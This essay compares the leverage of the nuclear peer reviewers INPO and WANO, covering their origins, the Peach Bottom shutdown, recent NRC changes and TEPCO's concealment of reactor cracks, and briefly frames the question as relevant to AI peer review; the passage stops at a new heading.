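# Why WANO has less leverage than INPO, and what follows for international AI peer review

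## How INPO and WANO came about and what each may do

In the nuclear power industry, a peer review is an inspection of a company's operations by experts who come largely from other nuclear power companies. Two industry bodies organise these reviews. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), founded in 1979, reviews plants in the United States. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989, does similar work worldwide. Neither belongs to a government or can revoke a plant's operating licence.

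INPO and WANO differ in leverage, meaning a reviewer's ability to make a reluctant company act on its findings. American executives have lost their jobs over INPO's criticism, while companies have often noted WANO's criticism without acting on it. The usual explanation is that INPO has a strong national regulator behind it and WANO has no enforcer. Whether that explanation is right also matters for AI, because the companies that build the most capable models work in several countries, and any scheme for them to inspect one another would also have to work without a world government.

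### Operators, regulators and licences

An operator is the company or public authority that runs a nuclear plant. One plant, or station, often has several reactors, which the industry calls units. In 2002 Zack Pate, then WANO's chairman, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the world had about 440 units at some 200 stations (*Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators*, 2002).

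A regulator is the government body that decides whether an operator may run its reactors. In the United States this is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its main instrument is the operating licence, which carries conditions and usually an end date. For example, the three licences at Browns Ferry, a plant in the south-eastern United States, were due to expire between 2013 and 2016, and the owner planned to ask the NRC for another twenty years (WANO, 2003). An operator that loses its licence or fails to renew it is left with an expensive plant that cannot generate electricity. A regulator can therefore serve as a backstop to peer review, because it can impose legal consequences if the review fails or the company ignores it.

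All of this authority is national. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (Monica Washington, 1997) traces safety controls to national legislation, licence conditions and the demands of national regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, writes safety standards, but states may choose whether to adopt them. The agency can insist on them only in its own operations and in projects it assists. Some early agreements allowed it to send safety inspectors to nuclear facilities, but Washington found that it had never made an uninvited safety inspection.

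### Two accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a serious accident. President Carter set up the Kemeny Commission to investigate, and the American utilities founded INPO that December in response to the commission's recommendations, according to INPO's *Our history*. INPO's work came to include accrediting training programmes and auditing plants, and utility officials themselves described the audits as tough, according to Claims Journal (2010).

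The industry concluded that safety depended on how operators managed their plants. Lord Marshall, the British electricity executive who became WANO's first chairman, made this case to the General Conference of the IAEA in September 1990. He argued that the United States had good technology and detailed regulation in 1979 and had the accident anyway. WANO's founders thus believed they had already seen the limits of regulation, which is awkward for the view that peer review is only as strong as the regulator behind it. As a utility executive, however, Marshall had reasons to prefer this account.

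In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union exploded and spread radioactive material across Europe. Senior executives from 29 countries met in Paris in October 1987 to plan an international counterpart to INPO, and in May 1989 nearly all of the world's 150 or so nuclear operators gathered in Moscow to sign WANO's charter. "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us", Marshall said at the opening session, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*.

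Chernobyl gave French and American companies a reason to care how a Soviet one ran its reactors, because operators with clean records lost business through someone else's failings. No Western country would have licensed that type of reactor, so in engineering terms the accident was little evidence about Western plants. Many Western governments slowed or stopped their nuclear programmes all the same. The Netherlands dropped its plans for two new reactors, and Austria, Denmark and Ireland gave up nuclear power altogether, as Washington relates.

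Joseph Rees named this predicament in the title of his history of American nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). He called the system that grew out of it "communitarian regulation", in which an industry presses its own members to behave. In World Nuclear News' *Changes for international nuclear safety* (2010), George Felgate, then WANO's managing director, argued that a chief executive owes it to shareholders to make sure every other company's plants are safe too, because one chief executive who does not believe in this puts everyone else's investment at risk.

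The argument explains why a careful operator would pay for an organisation that inspects careless ones, but it does much less to explain why a careless operator would listen. That operator keeps all the money it saves by postponing a repair, while the entire industry shares the damage from an accident. Sharing that risk also doesn't give operators the means to compel one another.

### What happens in a review

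A WANO review begins with a request from the plant. *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process* (Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen, 2003), a study for a research project funded by the European Commission, sets out the steps of the procedure.

WANO first assembles a team, typically a leader, an assistant leader and two reviewers for each area of work. There are at least six areas: organisation and administration, operations, maintenance, engineering support, radiological protection, and the plant's use of lessons from past incidents. The reviewers work at other nuclear plants, and WANO covers only their direct costs. Pate described to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a team of about sixteen that went to Finland's Loviisa plant, which has Russian-designed reactors. Nine members came from the Moscow centre's region. Most of the others came from elsewhere in Europe, but two came from the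 Atlanta centre and one from Tokyo.

WANO staff visit the plant beforehand, and the plant prepares an information package for each reviewer. The review itself takes about three weeks. The team spends the first week training and getting to know the plant. In the second, reviewers watch people at work, talk to them, and compare what they see with a WANO document called *Performance Objectives and Criteria*, which describes good practice in each area. They meet every day to discuss their observations and ask "so what?" about each one, to keep trivial oddities out of the findings. They also meet plant staff daily to check the facts. In the third week, the team resolves open questions and drafts its report. An "exit representative" joins then to make sure the team understands and agrees on what it will report.

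The report sets out the plant's strengths and its "areas for improvement", the formal term in WANO's *Peer review* for recorded weaknesses. The team leader finishes it about three to five weeks after the visit and presents it to the company's chief executive and the station manager at an exit meeting. A follow-up review under the same leader usually comes a year to eighteen months later.

Peer review can teach a willing plant something. At the South Ukraine plant in 2003, the deputy to the director general was confident in the fire protection until the reviewers found many problems with it. He told WANO's magazine that this was extremely helpful, though the magazine was unlikely to print a complaint. Pate estimated that perhaps half the benefit came from the plant's own preparations before the team arrived.

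The plant is responsible for acting on WANO's report, and WANO treats the station manager as the customer. If the plant is unwilling to act, the procedure has no further step. Wahlström and colleagues noted that reviewers' observations tended to recur, and that WANO's staff, when asked, had no clear view of how best to deal with this. The researchers suggested that findings may be too abstract to connect with daily work, that they may reflect organisational dilemmas with no good solution, or that plant staff may have too much else to do. None of these explanations concerns enforcement. A regulator's threat might get an overloaded plant to make a fix sooner, but it would not make a vague finding usable.

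### The terms of membership

Marshall described WANO to the IAEA's conference as "a kind of club". Membership was voluntary, and WANO was neither an intergovernmental body nor a regulator. The IAEA's *Operators* still describes it as having no direct association with governments. Its members fund it through subscriptions. In 1998 the director of its London centre told Nuclear Engineering International, "We need to be responsive to our members". An inspector would be unlikely to say this about the operators it inspects.

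Marshall called secrecy the golden rule. It applied at first to the reports in which operators told each other about their own mishaps, because people would not describe their errors frankly if the description might reach a newspaper. When WANO began to review plants, it extended the same protection to the results. World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO* (2009) reported that the association considered its strict code of confidentiality essential to open and honest exchange. Wahlström and colleagues agreed that it helped. IAEA reviews need a government's agreement and their results often become public, so reviewers tend to write diplomatically. A confidential team can be franker, though even at WANO the team leader had to polish blunt statements. The drawback is that investors, journalists and neighbours, any of whom might press a company to act, normally never learn about the problems a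 review finds.

Power within WANO lay with its four regional centres, in Atlanta, Paris, Moscow and Tokyo, each of which came to have its own governing board. The London office was a coordinating centre, and "literally that", as Pate told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Members chose a region partly by geography and partly by technology. Romania, which had a Canadian-designed plant, joined Atlanta, and every member of the Moscow centre ran Russian-designed reactors. The regional structure helped with language and culture, but it also meant that operators with similar habits could end up judging one another. Pate acknowledged that regions sometimes staffed a review team entirely from their own members, and thought London should discourage this.

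Until 2010 each country had one ordinary voting member in WANO, however many nuclear companies it contained. American companies joined through INPO, which shared a building with WANO's Atlanta centre and whose reviews counted towards the companies' obligations. Members voted unanimously to replace this arrangement at the February 2010 general meeting, and any company that owned or operated a nuclear plant gained the right to join. Felgate said the older rule had been right for its time. However, it put a national representative between WANO and the individual company, and only the company could fix any problems.

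WANO also gave no compulsory grades. INPO rates every plant it evaluates, and those ratings are part of why it has leverage. A WANO member could choose whether to get an overall assessment of its performance, and in 2002 only about a quarter of the countries asked for one.

### Why the terms were so mild

Marshall told the IAEA's conference that WANO could not be effective if some operators stayed out. This follows from the hostage argument, because an association without the careless operators would miss the plants it was meant to reach. No law required operators to join, so the founders needed terms that even the most reluctant operator would accept. In 1989, that meant terms acceptable in both Moscow and Atlanta.

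For decades, governments had refused international oversight much stronger than this. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for an international authority over all atomic energy. Washington describes how states went on resisting international safety rules into the 1990s, partly because their reactors differed and they weighed cost against risk differently, and in some cases because they feared that common rules would be set at the lowest level everyone could accept. An association that demanded public reports or the power to order repairs would have faced the same resistance.

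It is therefore plausible that WANO achieved its broad membership by asking little of its members, but the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody seems to have proposed tougher terms in 1989 and lost members as a result. Later experience suggests that the founders may have been able to ask for more, or that members became willing to accept more over time. Hosting reviews was once optional but is now an obligation of membership, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. WANO's chief executive, Peter Prozesky, could still say in that publication's *Building on the past* that every commercial operator belonged. Mitchell (2019), writing as WANO's chairman, said the same in *WANO's Contribution to Safe Nuclear Power Development*. Even if mild terms were needed to get every operator to join, they may not have been needed to keep them.

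### The slow spread of reviews

Peer review was not among WANO's original programmes. In its early years, WANO concentrated on getting operators to meet. Marshall's target in 1990 was for every plant in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe to take part in at least one exchange of visits. He singled out the Zaporizhzhia plant, which had agreed with an American utility to lengthen its exchanges from two weeks to three months.

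According to its published timeline, WANO set up a pilot programme in 1991 and conducted its first review in 1992, at the Paks plant in Hungary. It planned two pilots in each region, after which the hosts would tell other members how the reviews had gone. The hosts spoke well of them, and other members slowly came to accept reviews. *Update on WANO* (Pate, 2002) lists 8 reviews by the end of 1993, 24 by 1995, 62 by 1997, 112 by 1999 and 161 by 2001. Some of these were repeat visits. About half the world's plants had hosted a review by early 2000, more than ten years after the Moscow meeting.

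WANO's next goal was to reach every plant by 2005, and after that to review each at least once every six years, with some kind of outside review every three. INPO was then evaluating American plants every two years. WANO carried out its 200th review in 2003 at South Ukraine, eight years after the plant's first. Such long gaps weaken peer review whatever governments do, because they give reviewers few chances to catch new problems or to notice that nobody has acted on the last report.

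Pate was optimistic about the trend, but the first remaining challenge he listed for WANO was the "very small number of members whose participation is minimal". Under the hostage argument, these were presumably the members everyone had most reason to worry about.

### What "no enforcer" can mean

The claim to be tested is that WANO has less leverage than INPO because it lacks an enforcer. The claim could refer to any of three different conditions.

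The lack of a world regulator cannot on its own explain why WANO has less leverage than INPO. No world regulator backs WANO as the NRC backs INPO, and none is likely to soon. But INPO does well enough with only a national regulator, and every WANO member also has a national regulator of some kind. Some government therefore has authority over any plant WANO makes a finding about, yet that authority goes unused.

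Another possible reason for WANO's weaker leverage is that some national regulators are weak. When asked about regulators around the world in 2002, Pate told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that some lacked independence or authority, but he declined to name the countries. If this is the real reason, WANO's reviews should have more influence where the regulator is strong, and their influence should grow in a country that replaces a weak regulator with a strong one.

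The remaining possibility is that the reviewer has no channel to the regulator. Even a strong regulator cannot act on findings it never sees. NRC staff could read INPO's reports at the plants through the inspectors stationed there. WANO allowed its members to show reports to their regulators but did not require it. Pate believed that many members, perhaps most, did so, and that regulators who asked could generally see the reports. Even so, regulators had to know to ask, and they had to get the reports from the company being criticized. The lack of a channel would be far easier to fix than the lack of a world government, because WANO or a national regulator could fix it by changing a rule.

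WANO had by then bypassed that route once. Early in Pate's chairmanship, which began in 1997, a review team found what he called "really troublesome situations" at Chernobyl's Unit 3, which was still running next to the wreck of Unit 4. WANO's governing board asked the operator to give the IAEA a summary of the report, and the board informed the nuclear safety representatives of the G-7 governments. One result, Pate said, was a letter from the American vice-president, Al Gore, to Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, urging improvements at the unit. None of those outsiders had legal authority over the reactor. The board only had to decide that the team's findings mattered more than its own confidentiality rule, which Pate remembered as a difficult decision.

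## Peach Bottom and the sources of INPO's force

Pate had faced a similar decision about ten years earlier, as president of INPO. In January 1988 he wrote to directors of an American utility, blaming their top executives for the state of a nuclear plant, and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Within weeks the company's president announced his retirement, and its chief executive soon followed.

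The plant, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, became a symbol of INPO's power. But INPO had been warning the same executives since the winter of 1984–85 without success, and by the time the executives left, the NRC had kept both reactors shut for most of a year.

The best record of the case is Austin (1988), the covering letter with which the president of Philadelphia Electric Company sent the NRC Pate's letter and its attachments. The attachments include inspectors' field notes, which outsiders rarely see. Pate wrote his chronology to persuade the directors, so it gives INPO's side.

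### Two years of warnings

In December 1984 INPO evaluated Peach Bottom for the fourth time and found its performance declining. At the exit meeting, INPO's team told the chief executive, James Everett, and the chief operating officer, John Austin, that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. Plant managers believed that headquarters might overrule them if they became strict. The company drew up an improvement programme in 1985, which Austin later attributed to both the NRC's actions and INPO's criticism.

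INPO brought its next evaluation of Peach Bottom forward to December 1985. Its team recorded 431 deficiencies, and INPO put the plant in its lowest category, 5 ("marginal"). Of the 44 plants INPO had evaluated over the previous year, only three others had done as badly.

The company's managers came to the exit meeting in January 1986 well prepared. They successfully disputed four or five findings, and the discussion then dwelt on those. Pate wrote to Everett a few days later that even if INPO dropped a fifth of its findings, Peach Bottom would still have far more problems than most plants. He added that Everett's staff were using their knowledge to defend the status quo. Everett replied that Pate had misread them, that their objections were meant to help INPO improve its inspections, and that the company was already working on a programme to improve in every area.

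A small INPO team returned in April to check on progress. It noted that a technical adviser had come up behind the operator at the controls of a running reactor and kicked him behind the knee, so that his legs buckled. The supervisors who saw the horseplay did not reprimand the adviser. That month Pate also met Everett and Austin privately about an incident in March, when operators had mishandled the control rods that regulate a reactor's power. INPO had warned the whole industry about such errors in 1983 and followed up with a report. Peach Bottom's training coordinator put the report on the operators' required reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. INPO's reviewer doubted that its removal had caused the incident, because the plant's training covered the subject anyway.

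INPO chose when to visit, set the grade and had direct access to the top of the company, all without the NRC's help. The NRC was meanwhile applying its own pressure, as its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) recounts. In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw a reactor operator apparently asleep on duty. A year later the agency criticised the plant's management in a formal assessment and proposed a penalty for operators' errors. It had already issued three other penalties. An NRC briefing put the 1986 penalty at $200,000. In November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately to express his concern.

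INPO evaluated the plant again in October 1986 and raised its grade to 4. It saw progress in several areas, although the number of unresolved findings had fallen only from 26 to 23 in two years. It planned to come back for a full evaluation in ten to twelve months.

### The shutdown order

Late in 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric, the reactors' designer, to make the operators more professional. The engineers joined the shifts and saw how the operators behaved when no inspection team was there. According to Pate, they tried to get management to act, failed, and then went to the NRC.

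The NRC's regional office received the information on 24 March 1987. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) describes how the agency's investigators confirmed reports that operators had slept in the control room, played video games there and at times left it unattended. On 31 March the NRC ordered the company to shut Unit 3 within 36 hours, according to an NRC notice to other plants. Unit 2 was already down for refuelling. The order took effect immediately, as the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission noted when it took up the shutdown.

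The NRC based the order on a broad judgment that it no longer had reasonable assurance of safe operation. It concluded that every level of plant management knew or should have known about the operators' conduct and had done too little about it. The company had to submit a detailed plan for the NRC's approval before the agency would consider a restart.

The NRC acted on the engineers' report when it issued the order, but the best-known short account of the case gives INPO too much credit. *Changing Business as Usual* is a chapter in the report of the national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which was considering whether the oil industry should copy INPO. The commission wrote that INPO's inspectors began reporting problems in December 1984, including employees asleep on the job, and that these concerns prompted the order. But Pate's chronology first mentions sleeping operators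 in connection with the shutdown, and the field notes he attached describe horseplay and unauthorised reading but no one asleep.

### Why the warnings had not been enough

The simplest reason is that the plant could keep running. INPO could lower the plant's grade and send more letters, but the company still sold the electricity. Its insurer could in principle have put financial pressure on it. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the nuclear utilities, required access to INPO's evaluations as a condition of insurance, and in November 1984 the company authorised INPO to send them to NEIL. NEIL therefore presumably knew of INPO's concerns throughout, but Pate's chronology records no action by the insurer before the shutdown.

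INPO was also directing its criticism to Everett and Austin, who had reason to resist it because they had chosen the managers and approved the organisation that INPO was criticising. Pate marked his letters to Everett private and confidential, and his chronology shows no contact with the directors until August 1987, when a committee of the board asked for a briefing.

The company responded by writing two improvement programmes, reorganising its management and putting the manager of its better-rated Limerick plant in charge of both plants. Austin later wrote that progress had seemed evident by the spring of 1986. INPO saw enough improvement to raise Peach Bottom's grade less than five months before the NRC's order. A reviewer that depends on persuasion has to acknowledge progress, and a company can write programmes and reorganise much faster than it can change how people behave on a night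 shift.

INPO's inspectors also correctly identified poor supervision of the shift crews, but they never found the worst of the problem because their visits were scheduled and the operators knew when they were there. More legal authority would not have fixed that. The NRC had legal authority and had caught an operator apparently asleep in 1985, but it still needed the engineers' report to learn how common sleeping on duty was.

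Before March 1987 the company had responded to the NRC's criticism, penalties and private meetings much as it had to INPO's. The order to stop running the plant, which only the NRC could give, finally made a difference.

### How the executives came to leave

Even the order did not change the executives' minds at first. In April 1987 Everett asked INPO to form a panel to advise on the recovery, and INPO recruited four managers from well-run utilities and one of its own staff. But in August the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with the panel.

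The plan put most of the blame on the plant. It called for operators to undergo psychological assessment and commit to a new code of conduct, while headquarters admitted only that it had been slow to see the problems. Pate told the directors' committee that operators might reasonably ask why their managers did not need psychological screening too. The panel told Everett and Austin in June and again in September that it had strong reservations about their failure to accept responsibility at headquarters.

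In his August briefing, Pate also told the committee that the plan "may well lead to NRC approval to restart". He objected that any improvements would not last, because the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed. INPO was thus asking for more than it expected the NRC to require.

The NRC was just as dissatisfied. A senior official telephoned a member of the panel in September to complain that the plan blamed the operators for everything, and the panel member passed this on to the company. Three days later the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, told Everett and Austin at a public meeting that he was nowhere near authorising a restart. A trade newsletter that Pate attached to his letter reported that some in the industry wondered whether Zech was suggesting that the two men should go. In October the NRC's staff put the plan aside and waited for a better one.

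INPO kept up its own visits, and in September 1987 it again graded the plant 5. When an INPO team presented its findings in October, Everett asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let INPO see the records of its internal investigation. Pate telephoned Austin and argued that INPO, as a safety organisation, had an inherent right to know the facts. It had no such legal right, but Austin gave in after a long conversation. The records, about seven inches of interview notes, contained allegations worse than anything the company had told INPO, including one that everyone in the control room had once been asleep.

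Pate sent his letter of 11 January 1988 to the chairman of the directors' committee, with copies to every member of the board. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He wrote that the company had removed shift supervisors and the plant manager, but that no one at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable. He also wrote that the climate came from the highest levels of management and that the same managers in new positions were unlikely to change it, though he did not name anyone who should leave.

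Austin forwarded INPO's letter to the NRC on 29 January, saying it raised no new substantive issues. Four days later Philadelphia Electric Company announced his early retirement. The NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report* (Linville, 1988) recorded this change as a response to the letter. The company then announced a new president and a new head of nuclear operations, and said that Everett would retire after the annual meeting in April. Everett was to stay on the board as chairman of its executive committee, so INPO's success was more limited than the industry's retellings suggest.

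The new management submitted a revised plan in April 1988, and the NRC's staff accepted it in October. Between those dates, the agency fined the company $1.25 million, then the largest fine in its history, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. Russell (1988), the agency's regional administrator, reminded the company that the NRC's commissioners would make the final decision on restarting. Peach Bottom was still preparing to restart in March 1989, two years after the order.

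An NRC assessment credited the company's eventual change of course to "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". Dividing the credit further is difficult. Pate had told Everett in January 1986 that nothing would improve until Everett himself acknowledged the need for real change. Two years later Pate took a harsher message to the directors, and they acted on it. By then the plant was also earning nothing and could not reopen until the NRC was satisfied. INPO traced the problem to headquarters, and the NRC's order gave the directors an urgent reason to accept that diagnosis. Nobody can say whether they would have removed their president over a letter from INPO while the reactors were running.

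### INPO's means of pressure

The Deepwater Horizon commission described INPO as it worked in 2010, after it had added to the methods it used at Peach Bottom. INPO had about 400 employees, some 60 of them on long-term loan from utilities, and a budget of $99 million. Utilities paid according to how many reactors they owned. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so it could hire inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

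INPO had several means of pressure, roughly increasing in force, and the mildest was the inspection itself. Every 24 months, INPO sent a team of about twenty to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites, a third of them permanent inspectors and the rest on loan from the industry. The plant had to reply with a list of planned actions, and INPO followed weak plants more closely between visits.

INPO then graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, nearly all the rest received a 2 or 3, and a few received a 4. A utility's former chief nuclear officer compared a 1 to an Academy Award.

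The grades had most of their effect at INPO's annual conference for chief executives. INPO's president gathered the heads of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, in front of a larger audience, INPO announced only the 1s. One chief executive described the result as "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". Colleagues might then offer to lend the struggling company staff. Judging by Pate's chronology, Everett had faced nothing quite like this in the letters and exit meetings of 1986.

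INPO also drew force from insurance. NEIL could look at the ratings in INPO's office at least once a year but could not take copies, and it charged lower premiums for the best-rated sites. It also required its policyholders to be active members of INPO. A company that left would have to tell NEIL promptly and show how it would get equivalent oversight. No company had tried this, and the commission expected NEIL's board to quickly discuss cancelling the cover of one that did. A utility could therefore dispute INPO's findings but could not easily stop the inspections.

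The NRC was the highest level of escalation. INPO met the agency formally four times a year to discuss trends. In 1988 Pate had asked the company to pass his letter on to the NRC, but by 2010 INPO itself notified the agency when it found serious problems at a particular plant. Its confidentiality therefore covered only plants without such problems.

The commission also wrote that a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom kept operating for more than a year after it received a 5 following the December 1985 inspection. It was already shut when it received its second 5. The commission noted that INPO had not given any site a 5 since the late 1980s, so it may have been describing what people in the industry expected to happen. An owner might well shut its plant voluntarily after such a grade, or the NRC might step in once INPO had notified it. INPO itself cannot close a reactor. As GAO,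 the auditing agency of the US Congress, explained in a review after Chernobyl, the legal power to require corrections belongs to the NRC under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants without enough rigour. It has also asked whether an organisation the industry funds can be impartial.

### Does INPO's force depend on the NRC?

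Rees argued that peer pressure in the nuclear industry is credible because of the regulator behind it. An executive who ignores INPO risks facing the same problem later with the NRC, which can close the plant. Other executives also have a reason to press him, since a scandal at one plant could bring stricter rules for them all. The NRC can have this effect without acting, as long as everyone believes it would. Peach Bottom probably strengthened that belief, because every utility saw the NRC close a plant over its operators' conduct and then saw the owner's top executives leave.

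But a regulator alone did not produce peer pressure. The NRC was already operating before Three Mile Island, yet industry officials told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" in that period.

The NRC's strength when INPO established itself is also debatable. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In 1985 one of the NRC's own commissioners accused the majority of open hostility to the agency's regulatory mission. POGO chose these quotations to make a case against the NRC, but they show that the agency's own staff could describe it as weak. It still shut Peach Bottom, so occasional use of the power to shut plants may be enough to give INPO its force.

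The main objection to Rees is that INPO often gets results when the NRC has no grounds to act. A plant can meet the NRC's rules and still fall well short of the excellence INPO asks for. Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said in 2026 that INPO had at times noticed a decline before the NRC did at plants that met every NRC requirement. A manager trying to improve a plant's INPO rating from 2 to 1 is more plausibly motivated by pride, career prospects and the annual meeting of chief executives than by fear of a shutdown order.

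Some people who have worked in the industry offer anecdotal support for this. On the blog of Devanney, a critic of the NRC, a reader with long experience of federal regulators recalled that "We would bend over backwards to please INPO" but would fight the NRC when they felt justified. Another reader attributed INPO's early successes to the threat that a utility would lose its insurance, which would make NEIL the real enforcer. Neither comment is strong evidence, but the first fits how the two bodies work. A company can challenge a regulator through a formal process with lawyers, whereas arguing with INPO means arguing with the rest of the industry.

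Both views seem right about different plants. At a plant that already runs well, INPO's grades and the opinion of other executives can be enough to drive improvement. At a plant whose leaders deny that anything is wrong, Peach Bottom suggests that those pressures can fail for years and that someone must be able to impose consequences the leaders can't ignore. Leverage matters most at reluctant companies like that one, which supports Rees, although this argument rests heavily on one case. American evidence can't settle the matter, because INPO has always worked with the NRC in the background.

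### The NRC in 2025 and 2026

The NRC, the regulator behind INPO, has come under pressure since 2025. In February 2025 an executive order gave the White House a role in reviewing the NRC's rules, which had previously been final once the commissioners voted. President Trump's administration then removed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, and the agency lost its executive director for operations, its general counsel and many of its staff. An administration official told the agency to "rubber-stamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved. Further executive orders in May 2025 started a broad rewrite of the NRC's rules, due to be completed by the end of 2026.

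Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator*, summarised a private discussion of these events among former NRC commissioners and senior staff. One participant argued that Hanson's removal without cause would make the remaining commissioners more cautious about opposing the White House. Another thought that staff might stop expecting their managers to support unwelcome safety decisions. Several worried about the loss of experienced people. One participant thought that important oversight of existing reactors was being systematically dismantled, although another did not expect an immediate safety problem. The speakers were anonymous and had spent their careers at the agency, so they may have been inclined to defend its old ways. They pointed out that several legal protections remain, including fixed terms for commissioners and required majority votes.

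The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejects the view that the agency has lost its independence. He spoke in March 2026 at a session with the heads of INPO and the industry's lobby group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, which the NRC published as *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026). Nieh said the NRC still had its legal powers, based its decisions on technical evidence and was separate from the department that promotes nuclear energy. He described its work with the rest of the government to expand nuclear power as a purpose and denied that it amounted to undue pressure.

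At the same session, King said the NRC was considering "pretty ambitious updates" to its oversight of operating plants because the industry had performed well for so long. Nieh said INPO's work was one reason he felt confident about changing the NRC's programmes. Maria Korsnick, the lobby group's president, added that the companies and INPO will still be looking at anything the regulator looks at less.

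INPO has also changed its methods. Its president, Robert Willard, said that it now monitors plants continuously instead of forming a view every couple of years, and that it had not been very open with the NRC thirteen years earlier but was now much more so. The two also cooperate publicly. INPO contributed a section on the industry's safety work to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026 for an international safety convention, as it had to the previous edition.

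These changes could make INPO more important while weakening one source of its force. If Rees is right, INPO does well partly because executives fear the NRC, so the NRC cannot safely do less just because INPO is doing well. Closer cooperation would compensate only if the NRC remained willing to act on what INPO told it. There is no public example of an established American operator defying INPO since the changes began, but INPO's grades are confidential, and Peach Bottom's decline took years to become public.

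Some of the former officials wanted INPO and the Nuclear Energy Institute to speak up for a strong and independent regulator. Willard said in March that INPO believed in one and benefited from it, but he also said that the NRC was moving in exactly the right direction, so he was hardly criticising the administration.

New companies may be the first to test INPO's position. One participant in the discussion that Bowen and Ponangi summarised said that some reactor start-ups disdained INPO, were unwilling to join it and were taking advice from a government research laboratory instead. The same person believed that these companies and their financial backers had been behind the executive orders of May 2025. INPO's founders joined because an accident had frightened them, and their successors stayed partly because NEIL required it. A start-up without an operating reactor has less to fear from an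 accident or from NEIL, at least until it needs insurance for a plant.

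## TEPCO's record before the Fukushima accident

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) hosted WANO reviews and answered to a national regulator that could shut down its reactors. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. The following year, WANO's president said that international reviewers had found weaknesses in the Japanese system before the accident and that Japan had not acted on them.

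The accident was a failure of leverage if he was right about WANO's own reviews, but the little that outsiders know about those reviews suggests that they mostly dealt with other matters. No reviewer is known to have helped expose TEPCO's worst earlier misconduct, either.

### The hidden cracks

TEPCO had seventeen reactors, six at Fukushima Daiichi and the rest at Fukushima Daini and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. From the late 1980s, TEPCO repeatedly found cracks in steel parts inside the reactors during its own inspections. Each time, regulators required the company to restore the part to its design performance, which meant a long shutdown. During an earlier round of such repairs, in the 1975 financial year, TEPCO's plants produced only about 19 percent of their possible output. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) names these shutdowns as one underlying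 reason staff began to hide what they found.

TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified*, a table from the company's internal investigation, describes their methods. At Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1, staff found a crack in the pipework that sprays emergency cooling water onto the core. They installed four clamps and painted them black to hide them. At several reactors, the English versions of inspection reports recorded cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder that directs water around the fuel, but the Japanese versions left them out.

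In 1998 the ministry then in charge received an anonymous tip about cracks at Unit 2 and sent inspectors. TEPCO had the cracks deleted from the English report so that it matched the Japanese one. Staff also placed a metal plate at the base of the stand holding the old shroud to hide the damage from the inspectors. TEPCO deceived the ministry even though the ministry had legal authority, a specific allegation and inspectors on site.

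A later tip from an insider at General Electric, which had designed TEPCO's first reactor, had more effect. It concerned cracks in a steam dryer, which TEPCO had reported only in part and with a false date. It also concerned wrenches that a General Electric employee had apparently lost inside a reactor, though TEPCO could not confirm this. TEPCO's table describes both as cases filed with the old ministry, which ceased to exist in January 2001, so the government seems to have had the tip for more than a year and a half before the public heard of it.

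TEPCO disclosed the cover-up on 29 August 2002. In September it published its review of 29 cases. It judged that staff had acted improperly in 16, including 11 at Fukushima Daiichi, and found no impropriety in the other 13. It maintained that none of the cases had made a reactor unsafe.

In October the company made the more serious admission that employees had cheated in two rounds of official leak tests at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1. The tests were of the containment, the structure that is supposed to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), ordered Unit 1 to stop for a year. (The IAEA's later account names Unit 3, but TEPCO, which owned both, says Unit 1.) TEPCO then shut its other reactors one after another to repeat the leak tests, and by 15 April 2003 all seventeen of its reactors were down. The president and five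 executives resigned, and staff visited every household in the communities around the plants to apologise.

The TEPCO case closely resembles Peach Bottom. In both, people from General Electric informed the government, the regulator stopped a reactor, and the company's leaders left. But nobody credits a peer reviewer with any part in the TEPCO case.

Some falsification stayed hidden even after the penalties. In November 2006 TEPCO announced that staff had falsified data on seawater temperatures at two Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors. It then searched the whole company for similar cases and published the results in April 2007, along with an explanation of why its earlier search had missed them. It also added a "mechanism for speaking out" to the remedies it had adopted after 2002.

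### Could a reviewer have found out?

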